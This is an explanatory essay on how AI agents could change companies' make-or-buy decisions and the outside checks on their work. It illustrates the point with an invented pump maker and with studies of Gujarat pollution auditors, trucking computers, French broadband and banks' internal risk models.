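# AI agents, firm boundaries and the outside checks on work

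## Why companies buy work, and how buying it gets it checked

A make-or-buy decision is a company's choice between doing work itself and paying another company to do it. Car makers face it over seats and brakes, and nearly every company faces it over cleaning, payroll, software and legal work. Insourcing means taking over work that an outside supplier used to do. Since about 2025, AI agents have given companies a new way to insource office work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. It can read a draft contract, compare it with a template and write up the differences. Companies have often bought that kind of work from a vendor, an outside company paid to do work or supply a service. Buying work also brings in people who examine it for their own reasons, and some of them stop examining it when the company stops buying.

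Ostler Pumps, an invented manufacturer, signs about a thousand contracts a year with suppliers of steel, motors and freight. Before signing, Ostler sends each draft to a vendor whose staff check it for dangerous terms, such as unlimited liability or a price that the supplier can raise at will. Ostler's lawyers have ten days to reject a review that skips an agreed item, and Ostler pays only for reviews they accept. The vendor's contract sets service targets for speed and for missed clauses, and the vendor refunds part of its fee when it falls short. The vendor carries liability insurance, and its insurer asks how it trains and supervises its staff before setting a premium. Once a year the vendor gives Ostler a SOC report, an independent accountant's report on the vendor's internal controls. The vendor's managers also know that Ostler can switch to another vendor when the contract ends.

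These arrangements form a system of checks, though nobody at Ostler designed them as one. An outside check is any examination of work by someone who neither did it nor answers to those who did. Acceptance, service targets, penalties and the threat of switching vendors are contract checks, which exist only because Ostler buys the work. The SOC report is a commissioned check, an examination by a third party whom the company or its vendor hires. The insurer's examination is also a commissioned check, since the vendor chose the insurer and pays it, but the insurer loses money when the reviews are bad, which gives it a reason for care that an accountant may lack. Public checks are also available if these fail. They are examinations by a body that the company cannot dismiss, such as a regulator, an inspector or a court. If a missed clause costs Ostler a lot of money and the vendor refuses to pay,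 a judge may end up reading the review.

Now suppose that Ostler cancels the contract and gives the reviews to an AI agent. The checks that came with the contract end immediately. Ostler has no invoice to dispute and nobody to sue, because the work is now done by its own department instead of a counterparty (the other side of a contract, with its own interests, records and legal rights). The vendor's SOC report no longer covers the work. A regulator still has an interest only if its rules cover contract review regardless of who does it. Ostler's lawyers may still read a sample of the output, but the head of legal, who used to reject the vendor's bad reviews, is now the person who chose the agent and reports the savings to the board. The lawyers may read as carefully as before, but their reading is no longer an outside check because they answer to someone with a stake in the result.

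Ostler still depends on a vendor. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) describes in-house software development with AI as a hybrid, in which the company owns the code but depends on an outside supplier for the AI. Similarly, Ostler would have a contract with the model's supplier, perhaps with uptime targets, but Ostler would be responsible for making sure the agent understood clause 14.

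### What the theories of the firm imply about checking

Economists came to the make-or-buy decision through the more basic question of why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate production. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, answered that using the price mechanism has costs, such as finding out the prices and negotiating and concluding a separate contract for each exchange. Later economists grouped these with the costs of monitoring the work and enforcing the contract, and called them all transaction costs. A firm saves some of them by replacing many contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within limits. Coase also explained why a long-term contract for a service tends to be vague. The buyer cannot forecast what it will want, so the contract sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer fills in the details later.

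Coase was trying to explain the size of firms, and his argument bears on checking only by implication. Testing the vendor's reviews, reading its invoices and arguing over penalties are all transaction costs. Insourcing saves Ostler that money because Ostler stops doing those things, so part of the saving comes from checking less.

Coase's 1937 paper also notes that a manager who organises work inside the firm has to do it more cheaply than the market would, since the firm can always go back to buying. In-house work therefore faces some outside discipline, at least while there are still vendors. This discipline keeps costs down much better than it ensures accuracy, because Ostler can get a quotation from a vendor in a day but may not learn of a missed clause for years. The paper adds that governments often treat a market transaction differently from the same transaction inside a firm. Its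 example is a sales tax, which applies to what a firm buys but not to what it makes for itself, and so tends to make firms larger. A rule that required companies to inspect their vendors but not their own departments would work in much the same way, because it would make buying more expensive and a company could avoid the inspection by insourcing.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, turned the idea into predictions about which work companies buy and which they do themselves. People try to be rational but only partly succeed, so every complex contract is incomplete. Some of what matters about the work is left out or cannot be proved in court. How much harm this does depends on how much each side has come to need the other. If any competent legal-services firm could review Ostler's contracts, a simple contract is enough, because Ostler can switch firms if it is dissatisfied.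 Suppose instead that the vendor has spent five years learning Ostler's templates and its disputes with particular suppliers. Replacing the vendor would now be slow and expensive, and the vendor has knowledge that it can sell to nobody else. When something unforeseen happens, such as a steel tariff that makes every price clause matter, either side can hold out for better terms. As this mutual dependence grows, the advantage shifts to doing the work in-house.

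The evidence mostly supports this theory. Klotz cites a meta-analysis by Mary Lacity and colleagues of 191 articles on information systems outsourcing, which found that how specialised an asset was to one company was among the most consistent predictors of who did the work. The theory also implies, reassuringly, that companies lose little checking when they bring work in-house. The threat of switching suppliers works best on generic work, which the theory predicts companies will keep buying. The work they bring in-house is work where that threat was already weak.

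AI agents may undermine that comfort. In Klotz's analysis of company software, the case for building in-house with AI is strongest for custom applications that set a company apart from its rivals and for commodity utilities. The case for buying mostly still holds for regulated and critical systems, partly because certified vendors already have to show that they comply. Customers can replace vendors most easily for commodity tools, so if companies start to build those in-house, they will give up a check that was still working.

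Transaction costs are everywhere, so economists could use them to explain any arrangement after the fact, which gave the idea a bad name for a time. Williamson therefore held that a transaction cost matters only if it differs between the market and the firm. Lost checks should be judged the same way. Ostler has given up its acceptance test, but that proves little until we know what the company has put in its place.

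Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) argued that ownership matters when contracts are incomplete because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists this property-rights theory among the standard explanations of why firms stop growing. Suppose Ostler finds that a vendor's reviewer missed a clause and wants to know what else the reviewer missed, but the contract doesn't cover the vendor's working notes. The vendor owns the notes, so it decides whether Ostler sees them. If Ostler's own agent had done the review, Ostler would own the logs and could search them the same afternoon. On this theory, insourcing should make work easier to inspect, which is a point in its favour.

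The theory also covers effort. People invest more in what they own because they keep more of the gain and nobody can later bargain it away from them. A vendor that owns a library of dangerous clauses has good reason to keep improving it, because it can sell the improvement to every client. Ostler, with a thousand contracts, has less reason to build one. Ownership also gives Ostler the power to look for errors, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. When the vendor denied an error, it faced a customer who stood to gain money by proving it wrong. Inside Ostler, the people best able to search the logs may be those who would be embarrassed by what they found.

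In work from 1991 and 1994, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied a different problem: a contract can reward only what somebody measures. For example, a reviewer might divide eight hours a day between finishing reviews, which can be counted, and searching for buried clauses, which can't be measured. The pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus b for each finished review. If the reviewer can finish two reviews in an hour, that hour earns a bonus of 2b, while an hour of searching earns no bonus, whatever it is worth to the client. Raising b therefore produces more reviews and less searching. If the searching matters enough, the best bonus may be zero, which leaves a plain salary. This is one reason to employ people instead of contracting with them.

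Contract checks can therefore do harm. A vendor that pays a penalty for lateness will be punctual, but it may neglect everything the target doesn't cover. If a company brings the work in-house and drops a badly chosen target, the work might even improve.

The difficulty remains when the worker is a machine, however. Hadfield and Koh compare an incomplete contract to the reward specified for an AI system, because the system's designer cannot write down everything that matters either. They raise the possibility that designers might build agents with no inclination to shirk, which firms would not need to monitor, but they also warn against assuming that an agent built for a goal is really pursuing it. The warning should matter more to Ostler than the possibility, because laziness causes only some of a human reviewer's mistakes. An agent that never tires can still misread clause 14 and repeat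 the same error a thousand times.

### The volume at which insourcing pays

None of these theories gives Ostler a number. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a simple one in a study of legal services. A company needs q units a year of some recurring kind of work. Buying costs p per unit. Doing it in-house costs c per unit, plus a fixed sum F each year for keeping up the necessary "knowledge, oversight, and coordination". The company compares F + qc with qp. As long as p is greater than c, making costs no more than buying once the volume reaches

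q* = F / (p − c).

The formula applies to one category of work at a time, so Ostler could bring its contract reviews in-house and still buy its litigation work.

Let F be $200,000 a year, for software, set-up and part of a lawyer's time. The vendor charges $500 a review and the agent costs $100 a review, a saving of $400. The threshold is therefore 200,000 / 400, or 500 reviews a year. Ostler, with 1,000 reviews a year, pays the vendor $500,000 and could apparently do the work itself for $300,000.

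Vendors can use AI too, so cheaper AI does not necessarily push work in-house. If Ostler's vendor adopts AI and cuts its price to $300, the threshold doubles to 1,000. If the fixed cost of running an agent then halves to $100,000, the threshold drops back to 500. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the net effect as ambiguous, and their data on lawyers' jobs show no clear move in-house so far.

F includes the cost of oversight. Suppose $80,000 of Ostler's $200,000 pays for a lawyer to reread a sample of the agent's reviews. Without the lawyer, F is $120,000 and the threshold falls to 300. Insourcing will therefore appear to pay off at a lower volume for a company that skimps on checking.

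The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose each error costs $10,000. The vendor errs in 2% of reviews, an expected loss of $200 per review, and repays a quarter of it. Ostler bears the other $150, which brings the total cost of a bought review to $650. The agent errs in 4% of reviews, an expected loss of $400 that nobody repays, so an in-house review costs $500 in total. Including errors therefore shrinks the gap between buying and making from $400 to $150 and raises the threshold to 1,333.

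| What the company counts | Cost of a bought review | Unit cost in-house | Threshold (reviews a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | $500 | $100 | 500 |
| Prices and errors | $650 | $500 | 1,333 |
| The same, if it believes its agent errs in only 2% of reviews | $650 | $300 | 571 |
| Prices and errors, if half of each loss falls on other people | $575 | $300 | 727 |

At 1,000 reviews, Ostler would now spend less by buying them. Buying costs $650,000 a year in total, and doing them in-house costs $700,000. The accounts may not show this for some time, because the $200,000 saving on fees appears in the first year's budget, while the losses come later, in other departments, as bad deals with suppliers.

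The lower rows of the table show two ways to get the answer wrong. Ostler has some idea of the vendor's error rate, because its lawyers tested the reviews and fought over the failures, but it will learn the agent's rate only if somebody measures it. If the managers assume that the agent is as accurate as the vendor, they will set the threshold at 571 and insource at a loss. In the bottom row, half of each loss falls on Ostler's customers or suppliers, who have no way to recover it. Insourcing at 1,000 reviews is then a sound decision for Ostler but a bad one for everybody taken together. Fixing that would take a public check, or some other way of making Ostler pay for those losses, because better arithmetic at Ostler would not change who bears them.

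### Outside checkers who find nothing

Ostler's obvious remedy is to keep the agent and pay an outsider to check it. Whether that helps depends on the checker's miss rate, the share of real errors that a check fails to catch. Suppose the checker charges $60 a review. A checker who misses half of the agent's errors saves Ostler $200 a review, which brings the in-house unit cost down to $360 and the threshold to about 690. Insourcing then pays after all. A checker who misses nine errors in ten saves only $40, less than the fee, so Ostler would do better with no checker. The check is worth its fee only if the miss rate is below 85%.

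A miss rate like that can arise in two ways. The first is through correlated errors, which the doer and the checker both tend to make, so the second look catches less than it seems to. Hadfield and Koh point out that when firms copy the same AI agent within and between them, its mistakes may be correlated and not cancel out. A checker that runs on the same model as Ostler's agent may well get the same clause wrong. The second way requires no technical failing, because the checker may see the error and have good reason not to report it.

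The Indian state of Gujarat is an unusually well-measured case of that second failure. In 1996 its High Court set up a system of yearly environmental audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Although a court had ordered the audits, they were still commissioned checks, because each plant hired its auditor and could hire a different one next time.

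Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, picked at random, went on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. The auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

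Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also measured a sample of the untreated plants, which were still audited under the old system. They found 55.7% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. So about 44 of every 100 readings were over the limit, and auditors reported about 29 of those as within it, a miss rate of roughly 65%. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

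Under the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. So the fall was not merely the result of better terms attracting better auditors. The firms that worked for both presumably used much the same equipment, but they told the truth more often when the client could not drop them and somebody might repeat the measurement.

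Honest reports also led plants to cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. That figure depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give decent reasons for thinking those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, probably because the regulator treated them much more harshly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

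The experiment cannot show which of the changes produced the results, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The pollution that auditors reported in the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, at the start of the second year. This hints that the bonus mattered, but the comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues also allow that the effects might fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. The results persuaded the regulator to issue new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study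 shows they reduce pollution*.

An outside reviewer whom Ostler's head of legal picks, pays and can replace is in roughly the same position as the Gujarat auditors before the experiment. But a reviewer with fewer ties to the company also knows less about it, so the one with the fewest ties isn't always the best.

Accountants have argued for decades over whether one firm should do both a company's internal and external audits. Internal audit is a company's own examination of its controls and risks, and external audit is an independent accountant's examination of its published accounts. American companies could hire one accounting firm for both until 2002, when Congress banned the practice in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the frauds at Enron and elsewhere. The reasoning was that an auditor with two fees to lose would not stand up to the client. Those who favored allowing it argued that an auditor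 who had spent months examining the company's controls would understand its accounts better.

Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared companies from before the ban, and their results favored the rival argument. The risk of misleading or fraudulent figures in the accounts was lower where the external auditor also did the internal audit than where the company kept internal audit in-house. It was also lower than where the company had outsourced internal audit to another firm, even though that firm was just as much an outsider and had no audit of the accounts to protect.

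This is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The finance magazine CFO, reporting on an earlier version of the study, described a sample of 166 listed companies with data from 2000 to 2002. Nobody assigned those companies their auditors at random, so companies with clean books may have been more willing to let their external auditor see everything. The measure of risk drew on a commercial firm's scores for the likelihood of events such as lawsuits and corrected accounts, not on proven fraud. Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told CFO that the study was very narrow because internal auditors also look at operations, legal compliance and strategy. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right that a study of misleading accounts cannot show whether anybody was still checking those other areas.

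The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gujarat's auditors had neither the samples nor a reason to be truthful, and the experiment supplied both by paying enough to cover the measurements and no longer letting plants choose their auditors. The American auditors already knew their clients well, and the evidence suggests that this knowledge helped the audits more than the extra fee hurt them by reducing independence. If that is right, Ostler should want a checker who knows its contracts and loses nothing by finding fault. The most likely candidate may be the vendor it has just dismissed, whose staff have read those contracts for years and would be glad to catch the agent in a mistake, though perhaps too eager to find one.

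## Computers in American trucks: cheaper monitoring moved work both ways

Between 1987 and 1997, American companies put on-board computers in about a third of the country's tractor-trailers. Simple computers recorded how drivers handled the trucks. Advanced ones, which were more expensive, also let the office follow a truck's position and send messages to the cab. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) found that simple computers moved hauling in-house, while advanced ones moved it to outside firms.

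A company with goods to move, called a shipper, can run a private fleet, with its own trucks and employees as drivers, or it can pay a for-hire carrier, which hauls goods for many shippers. Carriers can likewise employ drivers or pass hauls to owner-drivers, who are self-employed and own their trucks. In 1987 private fleets ran about half of all tractor-trailers, and owner-drivers drove 14.6%.

### What a driver could hide

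Once a truck was out of radio range, about 25 miles, its owner knew little about it until it came back. Owners easily found out about late deliveries because angry customers phoned, but bad driving was much harder to detect. A driver could speed for three hours, spend the time he had saved with friends and still arrive on schedule, while the truck's owner bore the cost of the engine wear.

Some drivers also unloaded, sorted and stored the cargo, especially packaged goods and chemicals. Their employers could not tell how they divided their time between driving and handling cargo. A driver who lingered over the cargo could make up the time by speeding, so an employer who rewarded punctuality might get worse driving. Employers in this business regularly faced Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of paying for what can be measured.

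An owner-driver had less reason to speed than a company driver because he paid for the wear on his own engine. But by convention he could refuse a load. A dispatcher, who matches trucks to loads, might find a profitable return load and then have to bargain over it with a driver parked 300 miles from home. Carriers therefore used owner-drivers more where there was little to bargain over. In 1987 owner-drivers drove 18% of the trucks pulling trailers that usually came back empty, such as those for logs, grain and livestock, and 14% of the others.

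A trip recorder, the simpler kind of computer, cost about $500 in 1992. It logged when the engine ran, how fast the truck went and how long it stood at each stop. The driver handed in the data at the end of the trip, often on a floppy disk, so it could show that he had been speeding but came too late to help anyone find him another load. An electronic vehicle management system cost $3,000 to $4,000 and recorded the same things. It also transmitted the truck's location and let the dispatcher send the driver messages, so he didn't have to pull over every three or four hours to find a phone.

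### Why the two devices pulled in opposite directions

For-hire carriers are good at finding return loads. They know many shippers, and because they own the trucks, they keep more of the gain from a good match than a broker working for a private fleet would. Service work, such as helping with the cargo, makes return loads harder to book because it is less certain when the truck will be free. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict when a driver would finish a simple delivery to within half an hour, but only to within two or three hours if he had to help with the cargo.

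Carriers also waste some effort. They look for other customers who might want the truck, partly to bargain harder with the customer they have. For a haul with a given amount of service work, Baker and Hubbard's model implies that hiring a carrier creates more value than using a private fleet when

g − θs > h.

Here g is the return on effort spent finding a load for the trip back, s is the amount of service in the driver's job, θ is how much each unit of service reduces that return, and h is the return on looking for rival customers.

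With invented values of g = 10, θ = 1, s = 3 and h = 6, the left side is 7, so the shipper should hire a carrier. A trip recorder makes it easier to supervise drivers who do more than drive, so giving them more service work becomes worthwhile. If s rises to 5, the left side falls to 5 and the shipper should use its own trucks. The advanced system makes supervision just as easy, but it also makes the search for loads more productive. If it raises g to 12, the left side returns to 7 and the shipper should hire a carrier again.

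Baker and Hubbard tested this with Census Bureau surveys of truck owners from 1987, 1992 and 1997, each covering roughly 19,000 to 32,000 tractor-trailers. Because the surveys did not follow the same trucks over time, they sorted the trucks into thousands of narrow groups, such as New Jersey trucks that carried chemicals long distances in tankers, and compared groups that adopted different computers. The table gives the average share of trucks in private fleets.

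| Period | What the group adopted | Private share at start | Private share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1992 | Few computers | 54% | 54% |
| 1987–1992 | Mostly trip recorders | 50% | 54% |
| 1987–1992 | Mostly advanced systems | 33% | 32% |
| 1992–1997 | Few computers | 57% | 55% |
| 1992–1997 | Mostly trip recorders | 50% | 54% |
| 1992–1997 | Mostly advanced systems | 42% | 39% |

With controls for trailer type and the local market, the private share rose by about 2 points more in a group where 20 percentage points more of the trucks got trip recorders. Moving 20% of trucks from trip recorders to advanced systems was associated with a 3-point shift toward for-hire carriers. Together, these estimates imply that an advanced system, compared with no computer, moved work to for-hire carriers, but only by about 1 point for every 20 points of adoption.

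A further test supports the explanation. If recorders worked by making service jobs easier to supervise, they should have made no difference where drivers only drove. Baker and Hubbard found no measurable effect among trucks carrying goods such as lumber and machinery, which drivers rarely unload. Among trucks carrying food or mixed cargo, the same 20-point rise in adoption went with a shift of about 3 points toward private fleets. A general trend toward both computers and private fleets would not easily produce that difference.

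Still, trucks did not get computers at random. Comparing changes within groups removes differences that stayed fixed, but some differences may have changed over time. A shipper whose routes became more regular might have bought recorders and expanded its own fleet for the same reason. A shipper that modernised its warehouses might have wanted to track its goods and also stopped needing drivers to unload them. Baker and Hubbard tried to address this by using factors that affected the value of a computer but probably not the choice of fleet, such as how much a truck drove outside its home state, since computers simplified the records for state fuel taxes. The results were in the same direction but too imprecise to separate the two devices' effects.

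The size of the overall effect is even less certain. Private fleets had 52% of trucks in 1997. If nobody had adopted computers, they would have had 53% by one estimate and almost 60% by another. In the first five years, the predicted pattern appeared only on long hauls, and it became general only after 1992. The evidence for the direction of the two effects is fairly good, but it doesn't justify applying the percentages to another industry.

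### Measuring the driver instead of selling him the truck

The companion paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004), looks at who owned the trucks. Between 1987 and 1992, owner-drivers' share of tractor-trailers fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. On trips of more than 200 miles, where speeding is easiest to hide, it fell from 21.1% to 13.9%. A 20-percentage-point rise in computer use was associated with a fall of 8% in owner-drivers' share, and of 15% on long hauls. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the total decline to on-board computers.

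Once a company could see how fast its drivers went, it no longer had to rely on them owning their trucks to make them careful. Owning the truck also gave the company the right to decide where the truck went next. Fuel use gives some support to this account. Among long-haul trucks driven by company employees, those with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without computers, compared with a difference of only 0.13 among trucks driven by their owners. The gap of 0.16 is about what an aerodynamic hood saves, but it is only weakly significant because few owner-drivers had recorders.

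The ownership estimates also have a weakness. The main ones use only 426 of the 3,676 groups, those that had both employees and owner-drivers in both years. When Baker and Hubbard applied a simpler method to all the groups, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They explain, reasonably, that nearly half of the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so computers could not have reduced the number there.

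Trucking companies that took driving in-house therefore added a check. An owner-driver had paid for the damage his bad driving did to his truck, so few people needed to watch him. When the company owned the truck, it paid for the damage and had reason to read the recorder's disk. This was an internal check, since the fleet manager and the driver worked for the same company, but the recorder logged the speed whether or not either of them liked the result. The people waiting for the goods could still phone when a truck was late, whoever owned it.

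### Broadband and outside services in France

The same broadband connection can be used for both monitoring and coordination, which makes its effect on firms harder to interpret. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues, 2021) studies this effect using broadband's gradual arrival in France between 1999 and 2007. France Télécom, the dominant telephone company, had to upgrade each local exchange before the lines around it could carry fast internet. The economists combined the upgrade dates with payroll and financial records to follow cities before and after they got broadband, and compared them with cities of similar density in the same *département* that were still waiting.

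The comparison works only if France Télécom did not choose cities where outsourcing was about to grow anyway. It mainly aimed to reach many people quickly, so it connected dense cities first. In 2000 only 2% of cities had broadband, but those cities had about a quarter of the workers. Bergeaud and colleagues therefore controlled for density. They also found that recent changes in a city's mix of industries barely predicted when broadband would arrive, which supports the comparison.

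After a city got broadband, its companies spent more on subcontractors relative to their own wage bills and employed a narrower range of occupations. Cleaners, guards and drivers, as well as IT specialists and consultants, increasingly worked for firms that specialised in their services. In the published version, Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2025) confirm that connected firms outsourced more. They also report that when companies outsourced jobs, pay rose for workers in high-skill occupations and fell for those in low-skill ones.

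Broadband may have increased outsourcing by making it cheaper to deal with suppliers. But it also made companies more productive, and companies with more revenue tend to outsource more, so some of the extra outsourcing may have come from growth. The records show when broadband became available in each city, but not which companies used it. Every city had it by the end of the period, which left no group without broadband for a longer comparison. Outsourcing moved in the same direction as it did with the advanced systems in trucks, where better communication helped outside firms, but the French study cannot separate the effects of communication from those of monitoring.

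### Opposed forecasts for AI agents

AI agents can find suppliers, monitor them and do their work, so forecasts of how agents will affect firms depend heavily on which of these abilities the forecaster has in mind.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) concentrate on market transactions. They note that agents may be able to do the tasks behind transaction costs very cheaply, and they expect significant shifts in what companies make themselves or buy. Lower transaction costs would by themselves favour buying, though they also warn that agents could congest markets and make prices harder to read.

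In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict a "Great Unbundling", in which small specialists take over much of the work of large firms in fields where knowledge changes fast. They start with the cost of connecting suppliers. If 20 suppliers each need a custom link to every other, there are 190 links to maintain. With one shared standard, they need only 20, and each new supplier adds one.

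Klein and Wieczorek argue that the arrangement they forecast is stable only if the cost of verifying a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it. That may hold when each supplier's piece can be checked separately, but it may not when errors arise from how the pieces fit together. In that case, large integrated firms regain their advantage. Both are founders of Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the outcome, though they do state the condition under which they would be wrong.

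Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects work to move the other way. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of his 2026 argument, AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift production to their clients. Birjandi and Zadeh (2026), in *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry*, make a similar forecast for firms that supply economic analysis in antitrust and patent cases. They think overall demand for consultants will probably fall and some of the workers will move to clients' in-house units.

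Trucking has no precedent for this mechanism, because the on-board computer never drove the truck. Doing the work also doesn't determine who is responsible for it. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano gave liability as one reason AI cannot hold authority, since somebody has to pay when an agent breaches a contract or harms a third party. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) makes a related point about vendors of specialised AI software, arguing that agents make it cheap to assemble services from several vendors, but that professional sign-off and the evidence behind it often have to stay with a specialist firm. Ostler might let an agent draft its contract reviews and still pay a law firm to sign them, which would preserve some of the contract checks at a lower price.

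The economics writer Noah Smith thinks market dealings could become more expensive. In Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, he points out that the AI that helps a buyer investigate a payroll company can also help a fraudster invent one, complete with a website and satisfied customers. Even with an honest supplier, an agent's abilities and goals may change over a long contract, so the buyer would have to keep checking whether it was still dealing with the partner it had approved. If that costs too much, companies will do more themselves and grow larger, although Smith also expects many one-person businesses where long-term trust matters less.

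The argument about fraud is stronger than the one about instability, because a fake vendor threatens only a company that buys, while an unstable agent can also cause trouble in-house. If the supplier of Ostler's model updates it in March, the agent that read clause 14 correctly in February may misread it in April. Ostler can search its own agent's logs, which helps, but Noahpinion offers no evidence that checking an agent is cheaper inside a company than across a contract.

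The trucking studies also complicate the claim that cheaper monitoring favours buying. Monitoring is one of the costs of using a market, as Shahidi and colleagues say, but trip recorders moved work away from both for-hire carriers and owner-drivers. Employers needed the information more, because an owner-driver already lost money when he mistreated his truck and an employee did not. An AI agent likewise loses nothing when it misses a clause, whereas Ostler's vendor had to refund part of its fee. Better tools for catching agents' errors should therefore help in-house work most, while better tools for finding and connecting suppliers should help vendors.

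This is an extrapolation, and Baker and Hubbard left open whether their results would hold outside trucking. The comparison is also limited because an agent and the AI tool that checks it may make correlated errors, a problem that drivers and trip recorders did not have. Companies might then take work in-house because they believed they could monitor it, even though their checks were less reliable than a speed log.

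### What evidence would separate the forecasts

A company's headcount will not show whether work has moved into or out of it. Noahpinion cites a working paper in which Kim and Koning found that new "AI-native" companies have about 25% fewer employees than their peers. A company could be that small because it buys nearly everything from others or because its own agents do nearly everything.

Spending on vendors is a better measure but can still mislead, because AI may lower vendors' prices. Ostler could spend half as much on contract reviews and still buy all of them from vendors. Researchers would need to know how many units of each kind of work a company uses and who produces them. If cheaper dealings with suppliers are the stronger effect, the outside share should rise, and companies should spread their work over more suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek add that connecting another supplier should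 cost about the same however many there already are, and that the total coordination cost per task should stay steady as the network grows.

Garicano's forecast and Smith's both imply more work in-house, but for different reasons. If Garicano is right, the share of work sent to outside suppliers should fall fastest where agents do the work well, even if suppliers are no harder to vet than before. In-house departments might take on this work without hiring anyone, because existing staff could handle more, as Zhang and colleagues note in setting up their test on lawyers' jobs. If Smith is right, the cost of vetting suppliers should rise. Companies would then likely drop new and unfamiliar suppliers before old ones, and bring some work in-house even where agents do it only moderately well.

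Researchers would also have to record what each company uses AI for, and collect data for several years, since the trucking pattern was much clearer after 1992 than before. A survey that asked only whether a company used AI could easily miss its effects. By Baker and Hubbard's simpler estimate, the effects of trip recorders and advanced systems on private fleets roughly cancelled out between 1987 and 1992, so anyone who counted all on-board computers together would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

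## Banks' own risk models: letting the measured do the measuring

Banks can only estimate the chance that a company will default on a loan next year, whereas a trip recorder could measure a truck's speed. Since about 2007, regulators have let many large banks use their own estimates to work out how much capital they must hold, even though a bank that reports less risk can hold less capital.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders rather than depositors or other lenders. Shareholders lose first when loans go bad, so more capital protects depositors and the governments that insure them. Bankers generally find capital expensive and prefer to hold less. Most countries base their minimum capital requirements on standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the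 results and must hold capital worth at least 8% of the total, plus various buffers. Under the first standards, agreed in 1988 and known as Basel I, nearly every loan to a company had a weight of 100%. A $10 million loan therefore required $800,000 of capital, whether the borrower was financially sound or nearly bankrupt.

Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, recall that Basel I won praise for harmonising the rules but that people questioned its simple risk weights. Under Basel II, agreed in 2004, a bank could look up a loan's weight using the borrower's grade from an outside rating agency. Alternatively, if its supervisor approved its models, it could calculate the weight from its own estimates of how likely the borrower was to default, how much of the loan the bank would then lose and how much the borrower would owe when it defaulted.

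Banks had always judged their own borrowers, so this change took no lending work from vendors. It moved in-house the measurement that regulators relied on, which had previously come from the committee's fixed weights or could have come from a rating agency. The case still bears on AI agents because a company that replaces a vendor with an agent also starts to measure its own results. Banks are a fairly favourable test of that arrangement because public supervisors approved their models and could inspect them.

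### What a lower estimate is worth

Suppose that Ostler Pumps borrows $10 million for two and a half years, and that its bank expects to lose 45% of the money if Ostler defaults. The Basel formula for loans to companies then sets the capital for each dollar lent at

LGD × (D − PD) × M.

PD is the estimated probability of default within a year, and LGD is the 45% loss. D is the share of similar borrowers that would default in a year so bad that, under the formula, only one year in a thousand would be worse. M adjusts for the length of the loan and is larger for safer borrowers, because they have more room to deteriorate. The formula derives D and M from PD, so the bank's estimate affects all three.

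| Bank's estimate of PD | D | M | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 16.9% | 1.22 | $840,000 |
| 1.0% | 14.0% | 1.26 | $740,000 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 1.33 | $560,000 |

The bank halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, which cuts its required capital by about a quarter. The $740,000 that supported this loan could now support a loan a third larger, though nothing about Ostler has changed.

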